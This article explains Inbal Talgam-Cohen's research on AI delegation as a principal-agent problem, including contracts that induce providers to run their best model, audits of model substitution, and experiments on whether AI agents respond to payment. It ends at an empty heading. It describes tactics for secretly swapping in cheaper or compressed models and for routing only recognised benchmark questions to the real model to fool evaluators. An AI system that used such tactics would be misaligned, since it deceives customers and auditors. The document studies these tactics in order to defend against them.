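# Inbal Talgam-Cohen on AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem

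## What does it mean to treat AI alignment as a principal-agent problem?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with their users' goals. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. The principal benefits from the result but cannot see how much effort the agent puts in, and the agent bears the cost of the work. Inbal Talgam-Cohen, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, argues with several coauthors that people who delegate work to AI face a problem of this kind, and that economists' usual remedy, a contract, can help them too. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the payment for each outcome the principal can observe.

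Talgam-Cohen works on algorithmic game theory, the study of algorithms whose participants have their own interests. Her homepage lists a law degree, a Stanford doctorate in computer science, and a European Research Council grant, ALGOCONTRACT, which runs from 2023 to 2028 and supports her work on using algorithms to design contracts.

### The basic model

Economists developed the principal-agent model in the 1970s and early 1980s, and two of them, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, received the 2016 Nobel Prize for contract theory. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) restates the model for computer scientists, starting with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform for a lump sum. The designer does the work and the owner gets the benefit, but the owner cannot tell how hard the designer tried. This is an example of moral hazard, the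 agent's incentive to cut corners when the principal cannot see what it does.

Formally, the agent picks one of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. One action costs nothing and represents the agent's option to walk away. The principal sees the outcome but never the action, so the contract can base payment only on the outcome, with tⱼ paid for outcome j. If the agent takes action i, the expected payment is Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ. The agent then expects to earn Tᵢ − cᵢ, and the principal expects Rᵢ − Tᵢ, where Rᵢ is the expected value to the principal of action i's outcome.

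The principal moves first and announces the contract. The agent then takes the action that maximises Tᵢ − cᵢ, chance determines the outcome, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. If two actions earn the agent the same amount, the convention is that it takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it do so anyway. Together the two parties gain Rᵢ − cᵢ, because the payment between them cancels out. The contract therefore affects the size of the gain only through the action the agent chooses, and otherwise determines how the gain is divided.

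The model also assumes that both parties care about expected money and are indifferent to risk, and that payments are never negative. The last condition, called limited liability, means the principal can withhold payment but cannot fine the agent. It largely determines how much the principal must pay for good work.

### What it costs to buy the strong model

Suppose a firm delegates coding tasks to an AI provider, a company that runs models and charges for their use. An evaluator, here a set of automatic tests, scores each piece of code as a pass or a fail. The provider can run a strong model, which costs it 3 cents a task and passes 80% of the time, or a weak one, which costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. The firm sees the code and the test result. It does not see which model wrote the code. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

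At a flat fee of 5 cents per answer, the provider keeps 2 cents if it runs the strong model and 4 cents if it runs the weak one. A higher fee does not help, because the weak model is 2 cents more profitable at any flat price.

Now let the firm pay p cents for a pass and f cents for a fail. The provider will run the strong model only if

0.8p + 0.2f − 3 ≥ 0.6p + 0.4f − 1,

which simplifies to p − f ≥ (3 − 1)/(0.8 − 0.6) = 10. Only the gap between the two payments matters. Limited liability means that f cannot go below zero, so the cheapest contract that works pays nothing for a fail and 10 cents for a pass. The strong model passes 80% of the time, so the firm expects to pay 8 cents for work that costs the provider 3.

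The firm cannot bargain the remaining 5 cents away, because the provider can run the weak model under the same contract and earn 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 cents. It has to earn at least as much from the strong model to choose it. If the firm lowers the price to 9 cents a pass, the provider earns 4.2 cents with the strong model and 4.4 with the weak one, so it switches to the weak one.

A fine would remove the provider's surplus. Suppose the firm pays 5 cents for a pass and collects 5 cents for a fail. The gap between the two is still 10 cents, but the provider now makes no profit with either model, and the firm gets the strong model at its cost of 3 cents. Dütting and colleagues describe an older and more drastic version that aligns the two parties perfectly: the principal sells the whole project to the agent for its full expected gain, and the agent keeps whatever it produces. They set it aside as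 unrealistic because the principal usually has more money and can better bear the risk. This reasoning fits a freelance designer better than a large AI company, which is typically far richer than its customers. For AI services, the assumption that the agent can't be fined needs another justification, such as the difficulty an ordinary customer would have in making a provider accept fines for bad answers.

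The surplus also changes which model the firm will order. Let v be the value of a pass to the firm. The strong model adds 0.2v in expected value and costs 2 cents more to run, so it is the better choice overall when a pass is worth more than 10 cents. But the strong model costs the firm 8 cents, while the weak one costs a flat 1 cent. The firm will therefore order the strong model only if 0.2v exceeds 7 cents, which means a pass must be worth more than 35 cents. When a pass is worth between 10 and 35 cents, the firm orders the weak model even though the strong one would create more total value after running costs.

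The size of the surplus depends heavily on how well the evaluator separates the two models. The table changes only the weak model's pass rate in the example.

| Weak model's pass rate | Price per pass | Expected payment | Provider's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 cents | 3 cents | 0 |
| 40% | 5 cents | 4 cents | 1 cent |
| 60% | 10 cents | 8 cents | 5 cents |
| 75% | 40 cents | 32 cents | 29 cents |

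At 20% the weak model is so easy to detect that the price only has to cover the strong model's cost. At 75% the firm pays more than ten times that cost. At 80% the tests do not distinguish the models, so no price works. This last case falls under a general theorem that Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991, and which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) derive from linear programming in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. Some contract can induce a given action unless a mixture of the other actions produces the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, at a lower average cost. So a firm that wants the better model needs a test on which that model does better before any payment rule can work.

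With more than two possible outcomes, a contract that looks sensible can fail in a less obvious way. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and is equally likely to yield a result worth 1 or 7. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the contract pays the agent 1 for the middling result and 3 for the best one. Although it pays more for better results, the agent chooses moderate effort, which earns it 1 after costs, while high effort earns two-thirds. The principal's expected gain is then 2. If the principal stops paying for the middling result, both levels of effort earn the agent the same amount. Assuming the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favor, it chooses high effort, and the principal's expected gain rises to 3.5.

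A computer can find the best contract in any such case. For each action, it solves a linear program for the cheapest payments that make the agent choose that action, and then it compares the results. But the program needs exact costs and probabilities, and small errors in them can change the answer substantially. The best contract can even pay less for a better result. These problems have prompted interest in simpler rules, such as a fixed share of the proceeds, which earns the principal 3 instead of 3.5 in the example above. Talgam-Cohen and her coauthors later proposed cost-robust contracts for AI out of the same concern. These contracts work for every set of costs within a known bound.

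### From websites to AI agents

This theory began outside AI. In *Algorithmic contract theory*, an abstract for a June 2022 talk, Talgam-Cohen (2022) observed that algorithms increasingly deal with strategic, self-interested players who may game them. Her field had mostly studied mechanisms, such as auctions, which give people a reason to report their information truthfully. She proposed studying contracts instead, which give people a reason to carry out what the algorithm decides.

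Dütting and colleagues discuss AI briefly in their 2024 survey. They call moral hazard an obstacle to delegating any task to "human (or AI) agents", and expect contract theory to matter more as people rely on AI agents, meaning software that acts on someone's behalf, for complex work. They see difficulties that the classical theory does not address: the sets of possible actions and outcomes may be enormous, the principal may have to pick a team from a large pool of AI agents, and every side will be learning as it goes. They also see a possible advantage, because people program AI agents and so it seems reasonable to assume a "hyper-rationality" that is harder to attribute to humans.

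The remark is a supposition, and the survey gives no experiment to support it. In the coding example, the provider's choice of model depends on a tenth of a cent, and few people respond to incentives that finely. If AI agents did, contract theory would describe them better than it has ever described employees. Talgam-Cohen's later work gives some reason to doubt that they do. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports that in early experiments AI agents could predict what resources different tasks would need but could not reliably find the best way to divide a budget among them. By October 2026, Dütting and colleagues were listing "shifting assumptions about rationality and commitment" among the challenges that AI agents bring to the theory. They also expected AI agents to act as principals in contracts as well as agents.

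Talgam-Cohen's July 2026 chapter with Nicole Immorlica, of Yale University and Microsoft Research, contains the fullest statement of the view. It is about how to get economic value from work now that each human worker has a team of AI agents to manage. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen divide the answer into coordination and cooperation. Coordination means deciding who does what, in which order and with which resources. Cooperation means that the participants have reason to go along with the plan. Drivers, for example, need coordination to agree on which side of the road to use, and cooperation to stay on that side when crossing over would let them overtake.

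The two authors recommend using algorithms for coordination. In one of their case studies, an AI agent estimates how much each extra dollar would improve each part of a project, and a conventional algorithm then divides the budget. This kept more of the quality achievable with an unlimited budget than letting an AI agent divide the money directly, and the advantage grew as the budget shrank. Another case study draws on work by Mert Demirer, Immorlica and others. In it, a firm reduces human checking by giving AI several consecutive steps of a production process, so that a person has to verify only the last one.

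For cooperation, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend pay-for-performance contracts, in which payment depends on the measured quality of the result. A manager who hands a large coding job to a fleet of AI agents does not intend to read every line, so close supervision is impractical, and the manager would rather have agents whose interests already match the goal. The chapter's first recommendation is therefore to "use economics as a paradigm to model agents", treating AI as a strategic and rational player with its own incentives. They call this approach "future-proof" because they expect the behaviour of AI agents to fit it better over time.

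That is a forecast, and the chapter's half on contracts depends on it more than the half on dividing a budget. A good way of dividing a budget is useful even if AI agents have no interests, but a contract needs someone whose interests the payment can change. In the coding example, that is plainly the AI provider, a company that wants to make more money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen extend the idea to AI agents by assuming that the agents too maximise payment minus cost, an assumption they base partly on treating AI agents and their providers as one party. They acknowledge that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is less clear than that of human workers and depends on training. They also cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who had approached alignment through contracts in 2019, for the point that AI agents lack the common sense and shared values that guide people when instructions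 are ambiguous.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen doubt that companies will find the right pricing by themselves, even with so much money at stake. Early practices often become industry norms although better ones exist, and they suspect that this has already happened with AI pricing. Their model for what research can contribute is online advertising, where algorithms built on economic principles decide which advertiser gets which slot and at what price. The comparison is more encouraging about algorithms than about contracts, because an advertising auction deals with what bidders are willing to pay, while the hard part of a contract is effort that nobody can see.

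### A workshop and a grant

On 6 July 2026, the Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), the main meeting of researchers who combine the two subjects, held an afternoon workshop on the approach called "Incentive-Based AI Alignment" (ACM SIGecom, 2026). The organisers were Immorlica, Eden Saig, Alex Smolin and Talgam-Cohen. Saig is Talgam-Cohen's coauthor on the main papers about contracts for AI.

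The organisers asked for three kinds of work. The first was to explain the sources of misalignment in economic terms, such as one side knowing more than the other, or to estimate what AI systems value from the choices they make. The second was to study how markets fail when AI is misaligned, through moral hazard, algorithms that learn to collude on prices, or many firms relying on the same model. The third was to develop remedies. Contracts were one of the remedies listed, along with pricing, monitoring, bargaining, debate between AI systems, and social choice (the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision).

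They also defined alignment broadly, as the correspondence between what AI does and what people want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, defines the subject more narrowly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, as research into how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The difference matters for the coding example. On the workshop's definition, a provider that quietly runs the weak model has produced an alignment failure, since the firm wanted the best code and got the cheapest. Yet the weak model may have followed every instruction as well as it could, while the provider departed from the firm's goal by choosing that model.

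The institute nonetheless supports economics research through its Alignment Project, a fund whose partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. One of the projects, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the economics of rules and information to the control of advanced AI. Talgam-Cohen also lists a 2026 grant from the Alignment Project.

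Five days after the EC workshop, Talgam-Cohen was an invited speaker at *NExT-Game* (2026), an ICML workshop on game theory and machine learning in Seoul. The abstract of her talk, *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts*, begins with the case worked through above: a provider that charges by the token, the small unit of text in which companies meter AI use, has a reason to secretly route requests to a cheaper model. Other researchers have studied related questions. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) places Saig and Talgam-Cohen's papers in an "emerging line of research", alongside a study of the incentives that token billing creates and another on how to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. It considers open-ended use, such as monthly subscriptions, rather than single tasks. The length of the relationship is not fixed in advance, and the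 contract can end at a time that depends on the results so far.

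## How could a contract make an AI provider use its best model?

When a provider that charges by the token switches to a cheaper model, its customers may never notice. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that uses AI to summarise medical notes. Even the best model's answers vary in quality, so the company could mistake a cheaper model's poor summary for an occasional bad answer from the best one.

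The company could try to find out which model is answering. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the available methods and found none that works reliably on text alone against a provider determined to hide the switch. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell apart different companies' models about 98% of the time, and larger and smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. But a provider can also swap a model for a compressed copy of itself, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. The classifiers scored about 50% against that switch, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed either. Compressing a large Llama 3 model lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 78.2% to 77.8%. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, a statistical comparison of the outputs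 did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Two stronger methods need the provider's help. The first uses log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. These can reveal even that the provider has compressed the model, but the customer needs a copy of the true model for comparison, and most providers disclose few log probabilities. The second uses secure hardware, which can certify which model is running. In Cai and colleagues' test on a small model, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load.

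Auditing has improved since then. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flags a complete change of model 78% of the time and a small, honest change of settings only 8% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from ten families and estimates what share of requests a relay (a service that resells access to models) has diverted. Saig and colleagues instead leave the provider's choice of model hidden and change how much the provider earns from each choice.

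### An optimal test, scaled up

In their setup, the customer knows from past data how each of the provider's models tends to score, but not what the models cost to run. It knows only an upper bound, b, on the cost difference between the best model and the cheapest. A cost-robust contract has to make the best model the provider's most profitable choice for any costs within that bound.

To build such a contract, the customer starts with a hypothesis test, which is a rule for judging from a score whether the best model or a cheaper one produced the answer. FP (false positive) is the probability that the test classifies a cheaper model's answer as the best model's, calculated for the cheaper model with the highest such probability. FN (false negative) is the probability that the test classifies the best model's answer as a cheaper model's. The probability that it correctly identifies the best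 model's answer is TP = 1 − FN.

Now suppose the customer pays a sum B whenever the test points to the best model, and nothing otherwise. The best model earns the provider B × TP on average. A cheaper one earns at most B × FP and saves at most b in costs. The best model is therefore the better choice if B × (TP − FP) ≥ b, which gives

largest payment: B = b/(1 − R), where R = FP + FN

expected payment: B × TP = b/(1 − ρ), where ρ = FP/TP.

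Saig and colleagues prove that no cost-robust contract can improve on this. The test with the lowest R yields the contract with the lowest maximum payment, which they call the budget, and the test with the lowest ρ yields the one with the lowest expected payment. When there are more than two possible scores, a test can also give a fractional answer, which becomes an intermediate payment. Talgam-Cohen summarized the result in the abstract of her ICML talk, writing that optimal contracts "are essentially scaled optimal hypothesis tests".

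The formulas give the same 10-cent contract as the coding example. The strong model costs 2 cents more than the weak one, so b = 2. If the firm treats a pass as a sign of the strong model, FP is 0.6 and FN is 0.2. Then R = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the price per pass is 2/0.2 = 10 cents and the expected payment is 2/0.25 = 8 cents.

A firm that knew only that the gap was at most 3 cents would have to offer 15 cents a pass and expect to pay 12 cents. The required payment grows in proportion to that upper bound. If the best model costs between a and b more than each of the cheaper ones, the budget is at most b/a times what a fully informed customer would need.

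The contract also discourages the provider from diverting only some tasks to the weak model, which many audits fail to catch. At any price above 10 cents a pass, the provider earns less on each task it diverts, whether it diverts one in twenty or all of them.

Similar models are still expensive to tell apart, as in the coding example. Saig and colleagues show that the lowest possible budget is b divided by the distance between the best model's scores and those of the closest mixture of cheaper models. With a pass-or-fail evaluator and one cheaper model, that distance is the difference in pass rates. For the compressed Llama model, the difference on MMLU is about a third of a percentage point, so the payment for a right answer would have to be about 300 times what compression saves. A substitute that close would matter much to the customer only if the evaluator missed something the customer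 values, and the contract cannot protect what the evaluator misses.

### What not knowing the costs adds to the price

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, which are now obsolete. The provider could choose between versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the customer wanted the largest. They estimated running costs from energy use and electricity prices.

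They used the coding benchmarks MBPP, which has 974 entry-level problems, and HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten ones. Not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The MBPP contract was more expensive, even though the problems are easier, because the three models' pass rates were closer together on that benchmark.

The third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. Here the customer has to choose what to minimise. The cost-robust contract with the lowest expected payment costs $4.82 per million tokens on average, 15% more than the $4.19 it would cost if the customer knew the provider's costs. It pays only for answers with top scores, and then as much as $12.20. The contract with the lowest budget never pays more than $6.63, but it costs $5.48 on average. It pays nothing for the worst answers, a base rate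 for middling ones and a bonus for the best. With known costs its budget would be $6.16, so uncertainty adds 7.6%. (The paper prints 1.7%, which does not match its own figures.)

These are calculations from benchmark data, and no provider signed such a contract or changed models because of one. The calculations also leave out the customer's evaluation costs. This omission matters little for automatic code tests but is serious when a person has to read the answers.

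### Paying for a second look

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) add the cost of evaluation to the model. Under an adaptive contract, the provider picks an AI model and delivers its answer, and the customer gets a cheap first score, such as the answer's length or the result of a few tests. The contract states in advance which first scores lead to a closer inspection, which the customer pays for. It also sets the provider's payment for each first score that doesn't lead to an inspection and for each possible inspection result.

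Inspection can use up everything the customer stands to gain. In one of the paper's examples, a free model produces nothing of value, while a better one costs the provider 1 and produces an answer worth 2. The first score is the same for both models, but an inspection, which costs the customer 1, reveals which one the provider used. If the two sides cooperated perfectly, they would gain 1 together. But to get the better model, the customer has to spend 1 on inspection and pay the provider 1, which leaves it with nothing. By contrast, an ordinary contract without inspection always leaves the principal some share of a positive gain.

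The best adaptive contract can also be hard to compute. Once the customer has decided which first scores to inspect, a linear program can find the payments, but with 20 possible first scores there are more than a million inspection plans. Saig and colleagues found two cases that a computer can solve efficiently, both assuming that higher scores point to costlier models. In the first, the number of models or of evaluation results is small and fixed. With few models, some optimal contract requires inspecting no more first scores than there are models. In the second, the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model, so an optimal contract needs to pay for only one combination of first score and inspection result.

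In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known efficient method. Even approximating the optimum within a constant factor is NP-hard. In the proof, each of the provider's shortcuts shows up only in certain inspections, and the customer has to find the smallest set of inspections that catches them all. If higher scores do not reliably point to costlier models, finding the exact optimum is hard even with independent evaluations. The problem is easy for a customer who faces only a handful of models, so the hardness result matters more for fleets of AI agents with many possible shortcuts.

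In theory, a customer can save money by inspecting answers at random, and can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more when it finds the better model. In the example where inspection consumed the whole gain, suppose the customer inspects one answer in 100 and pays 100 if it finds the better model. The provider still expects to receive 1 for using that model, but the average cost of inspection falls from 1 to 0.01, so the customer keeps 0.99. The customer would keep even more by inspecting one answer in 10,000 and paying 10,000. Because every such contract can be improved in this way, no optimal contract exists. Few customers could afford these large, rare payments, and a provider that dislikes risk would not accept them.

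Saig and colleagues propose two restrictions, either of which guarantees that an optimal contract exists. Under the first, the customer can commit to payments but not to how often they inspect, so the provider will believe in random checks only if the customer is equally well off inspecting and not inspecting. The second forbids paying more after an inspection than without one, which suits code review, where a closer look tends to turn up bugs. Random checks can still save money under either restriction, though the savings are small in the paper's numerical example. The customer's total cost is 6.6 with fixed inspection, compared with 6.315 under the first restriction and 6.375 under the second.

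### Short answers and software bugs

For their first experiment, Saig and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with answers from many models. The provider could choose among three OpenAI models. The free first score was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and an inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the customer and that each inspection cost $0.30, the rate AlpacaEval reports for human judges. They estimated the provider's costs from OpenAI's public prices.

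| Model | Answers over 250 characters | Provider's cost per answer | Average value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 0.03 cents | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 0.03 cents | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.47 cents | $1.08 |

Under the optimal contract, the customer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins the comparison. The customer pays $0.03 for any long answer without inspecting it. The provider then does best by using GPT-4o, and the customer gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract.

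The table shows where most of that gain comes from. A customer who checks only length can't get the provider to use GPT-4o, because the provider can produce long answers just as often, 89% of the time, by mixing the two cheaper models. That customer has to accept GPT-4o mini, whose answer is worth $0.88. Under the adaptive contract, the customer spends about 8 cents to get an answer worth 20 cents more, with roughly 5 cents going to payments and 3 to inspections.

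The result holds up reasonably well when the assumptions change. Adaptivity still helps if inspection costs five times as much or a fifth as much, and it helps most when a winning answer is worth about $3. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the samples, typically by 1.5% to 21%. But in this experiment the provider only chooses which model to use. A real provider could also pad short answers past 250 characters and collect 3 cents for each.

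The second experiment uses SWE-Bench, where AI agents fix reported bugs in real software. The researchers used the success rates of six OpenAI models to simulate a first round of two tests, followed if necessary by a second round of eight. They assumed that GPT-5 was always worth buying, which is a strong assumption because it fixed 65% of the bugs, while GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. Because these success rates are so close, the formula for expected payment implies that a contract based on a single test would pay about 11 times GPT-5's running cost. More tests distinguish the models better, but the customer has to pay for them.

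As the cost of testing rises, the best plan changes from inspecting after two successes to inspecting after two failures, and then to never inspecting. At one assumed cost per test, the cheapest design has three tests in the first round and 17 in the second. The optimal plans never called for inspection after more than one of the possible first-round scores, even when the researchers made the tests correlated or added random noise to the probabilities.

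### Would customers buy AI this way?

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see three ways the market could develop. If providers compete mainly on performance, customers may keep paying for compute. If a few providers come to dominate and charge close to monopoly prices, only customers with enough bargaining power to set their own terms will get outcome-based pricing. Or outcome-based pricing may spread because customers like it. As support for this, they cite Amazon's 2026 guidance on the economics of AI agents, which recommends tying payment to measurable business results. A recruiting service, for example, could charge one amount for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire.

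Amazon's guidance is weak evidence of what customers sign, because it is only advice. Pricing by the token was still in use in October 2026, when *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* listed its 16 models by price per million tokens. Hires are also a noisier measure than code tests, because they depend on the applicants and the job market, and noise makes a contract more expensive. In addition, the customer does the scoring and can save money by marking a good answer as bad. The models in both of Saig's papers assume honest scoring. Automatic tests that both sides can run would help, but many tasks don't have them.

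Competition on price could make substitution worse. In the coding example, an honest provider has to charge at least 3 cents a task for the strong model. A dishonest one can advertise the same model at 2 cents, run the weak one and still make a profit, so a customer who compares only prices will choose the dishonest provider. A customer who tracks results over 100 tasks can detect the substitution, because the strong model should pass about 80 and the weak one about 60, a difference too large to be likely by chance. That customer can then switch providers. When customers are large and regular, the threat of losing them may deter much of the substitution that a contract would, without the extra 5 cents a task.

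It works less well against small diversions. If the provider sends one request in twenty to the weak model, the pass rate falls from 80% to 79%. After 1,600 tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is still one percentage point, as large as the drop itself. Reputation also protects some customers better than others. In an early version of the adaptive-contracts paper, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) remarked that customers could trust OpenAI to use the model it named, but that this might change as AI services multiplied. The two audits from 2026 target relays and gateways, which stand between the customer and the company that made the model. An obscure reseller has less reputation to lose than OpenAI does, so contracts are more useful to its customers.

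Certifying the model with secure hardware probably costs less than paying for results. It reduces throughput by a few percent, which is a small loss compared with the provider's surplus under the coding contract. But the provider has to agree to it, and a customer who knows which model ran still doesn't know whether the answer is good. Paying for results also gives the provider a reason to improve everything else that affects the score, including how long the model works on a problem.

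## Would contracts work on AI agents themselves?

A contract can influence an AI provider because the provider is a company that wants money, but it is less obvious that a contract can influence the AI agent doing the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that it can. They write that, in economic terms, pursuing a goal is the same as maximising some utility. For paid work, they take that utility to be payment minus cost, because a for-profit provider faces this trade-off and may pass it on to its AI agents, either by design or through training. Since language models can also understand and react to economic incentives, a contract that makes good work profitable should lead an AI agent to do good work.

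The two authors call this model "plausible and useful" and expect it to become more accurate over time. The step from utility to money is doubtful, because a chess program pursues checkmate and fits the economist's definition of a utility maximiser, yet no bonus would make it play better. The chapter cites a 2023 paper by John Horton and others, on language models as simulated economic agents, as evidence that models react to incentives. But a model can predict how a worker would respond to a bonus without responding to one itself.

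### Claude Code's effort setting

The chapter's own evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Users said it had become worse at complex engineering in early 2026. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed to two changes in a forum post under the name bcherny. In February, Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. In March, it lowered the default effort level to medium. The effort level controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that both changes saved computing power, which raised the provider's profit.

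This is good evidence that a provider can face moral hazard. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so the provider saves money whenever the model does less work. Fortune (2026) reported that people paying for the Pro versions of two Claude products could not change the default. If customers had paid Anthropic for working code, it would have had more reason to keep the effort level high.

But people at Anthropic chose the setting, and they gave other reasons. Cherny wrote that medium effort struck the best balance between intelligence, delay and cost for most users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, high effort had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic called the change to medium effort "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April after users complained. The chapter does not mention this. Anthropic also blamed a bug that kept deleting the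 model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write less. It did not list adaptive thinking as a cause.

Nothing in the episode suggests that Claude worked less to earn more. The closest case is adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much it reasons, but the subscriber pays the same fee regardless and the model receives none of the money.

### Offering a model money

Several experiments have tested more directly whether models work harder for a reward. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. The models got 68.6% of answers right when promised $0.50 for each correct one, and 68.1% when told they would earn nothing.

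Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has "no effort margin to adjust", because every query sets off a fixed computation. That goes too far, since many models reason for longer on some problems than on others, and Claude Code's effort setting controls this. The experiment also left little room for extra effort, because they set reasoning to high wherever the model allowed it and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens.

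Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks on which models could clearly do better or worse. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted about 94% of further choices. To that extent, the models behaved like utility maximisers.

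The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing what the prompt had promised. Work for an outcome the model ranked high beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. But a plain appeal to do well produced better work in 77% of comparisons, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

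So these models could vary the quality of their work and had stable preferences, but those preferences did not affect the work. This is a more demanding test of the chapter's argument than offering money, which a model cannot spend.

Results for older models were more mixed. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models, including GPT-4o, that they would earn $1,000 for completing a task. The models reported more motivation and chose the rewarded task more often, but rewards and encouragement did not consistently improve their work. Telling them that the task was pointless reliably made their work worse.

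In all three experiments, the reward was only a promise in the prompt, and a rational AI agent might ignore a promise it did not believe. But it is unclear what would count as a real payment to a model while models own nothing and have nothing to buy.

### When the payoffs are points in a game

Some models do follow incentives closely when a game spells out the payoffs. In Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an AI agent can answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee to look up a fact that saves its partner from an unsafe choice. If it looks up the fact, the team earns 1 point, of which the AI agent receives a share α. With a fee of k, looking up the fact earns it more only if

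α − k > 0.35.

At a fee of 0.10, for example, the AI agent needs a share above 45% to gain from looking up the fact. With a smaller share, it loses points by looking up the fact, even though the team benefits. Moral hazard arises in the same way in teams of people.

Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid the fee when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as exact, and Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the predicted point. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet it paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying lost it points. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping its partner safe. It was less generous in a fuller version of the game without a scripted partner, where a fee of 0.15 cut its lookups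 from 56% to 6%.

Sol's results are the best evidence that contract theory can predict what an AI agent does. They are weaker evidence that payment motivates it, because the game assigned it the payoff. Malenfant describes the test as measuring adherence to an "assigned private objective". If a model maximises its points because the prompt defines what counts as a good result, one might as well ask for good work directly, as Zhou and Ackerman did in their appeal.

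Fable 5 poses a different problem for the chapter's forecast. The model understood the incentive and acted against it, so better reasoning alone would not make it behave more as the theory predicts. A principal who paid it to look up the fact would often be paying for something it would have done anyway.

### Finding the most profitable action

An AI agent that did care about payment would still have to work out which action earned it the most. In the coding example, cutting the price from 10 cents to 9 cents a pass made the weak model more profitable by only a fifth of a cent. Talgam-Cohen's own experiments suggest that AI agents could miss differences like this.

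Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, ran the budget experiments behind the chapter's case study. Their team of AI agents plans a program, breaks it into parts, writes it and then refines it. ZEBRA is the method in which a language model only estimates the gains from spending and a conventional algorithm divides the money. For each phase, the estimate takes the form

quality = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

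where x is the money spent, a is the best quality the phase can reach, and b is how quickly it gets there. Each extra cent helps less than the one before. The algorithm shifts money between phases until the last cent spent on each one adds the same amount of quality. A phase whose first cent would add less than that gets nothing.

On 150 coding problems, with half the money the team would have spent without a limit, ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the unlimited-budget quality, compared with 88.1% for a model that divided the money itself. The model spent about a quarter on writing and half on refining regardless of difficulty, while ZEBRA moved money towards refining on harder problems. Even when the model was given its own estimates to work from, it scored about four points lower than the algorithm, so poor optimising explains at least part of the gap.

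Most of these experiments used the now-old GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the algorithm still performed best when newer open models did the estimating. The estimates also cost about a third of the budget at that level, on top of the money spent on the phases, so the method makes sense only for larger budgets.

ZEBRA tests whether a model can spend someone else's money well, not whether it would act to earn money for itself. But a contract designed for a perfect optimiser could fail with an AI agent that divides its budget in much the same way on every task. This is less of a problem for providers, since they can run an algorithm to find the most profitable choice.

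### Building the payment into the reward

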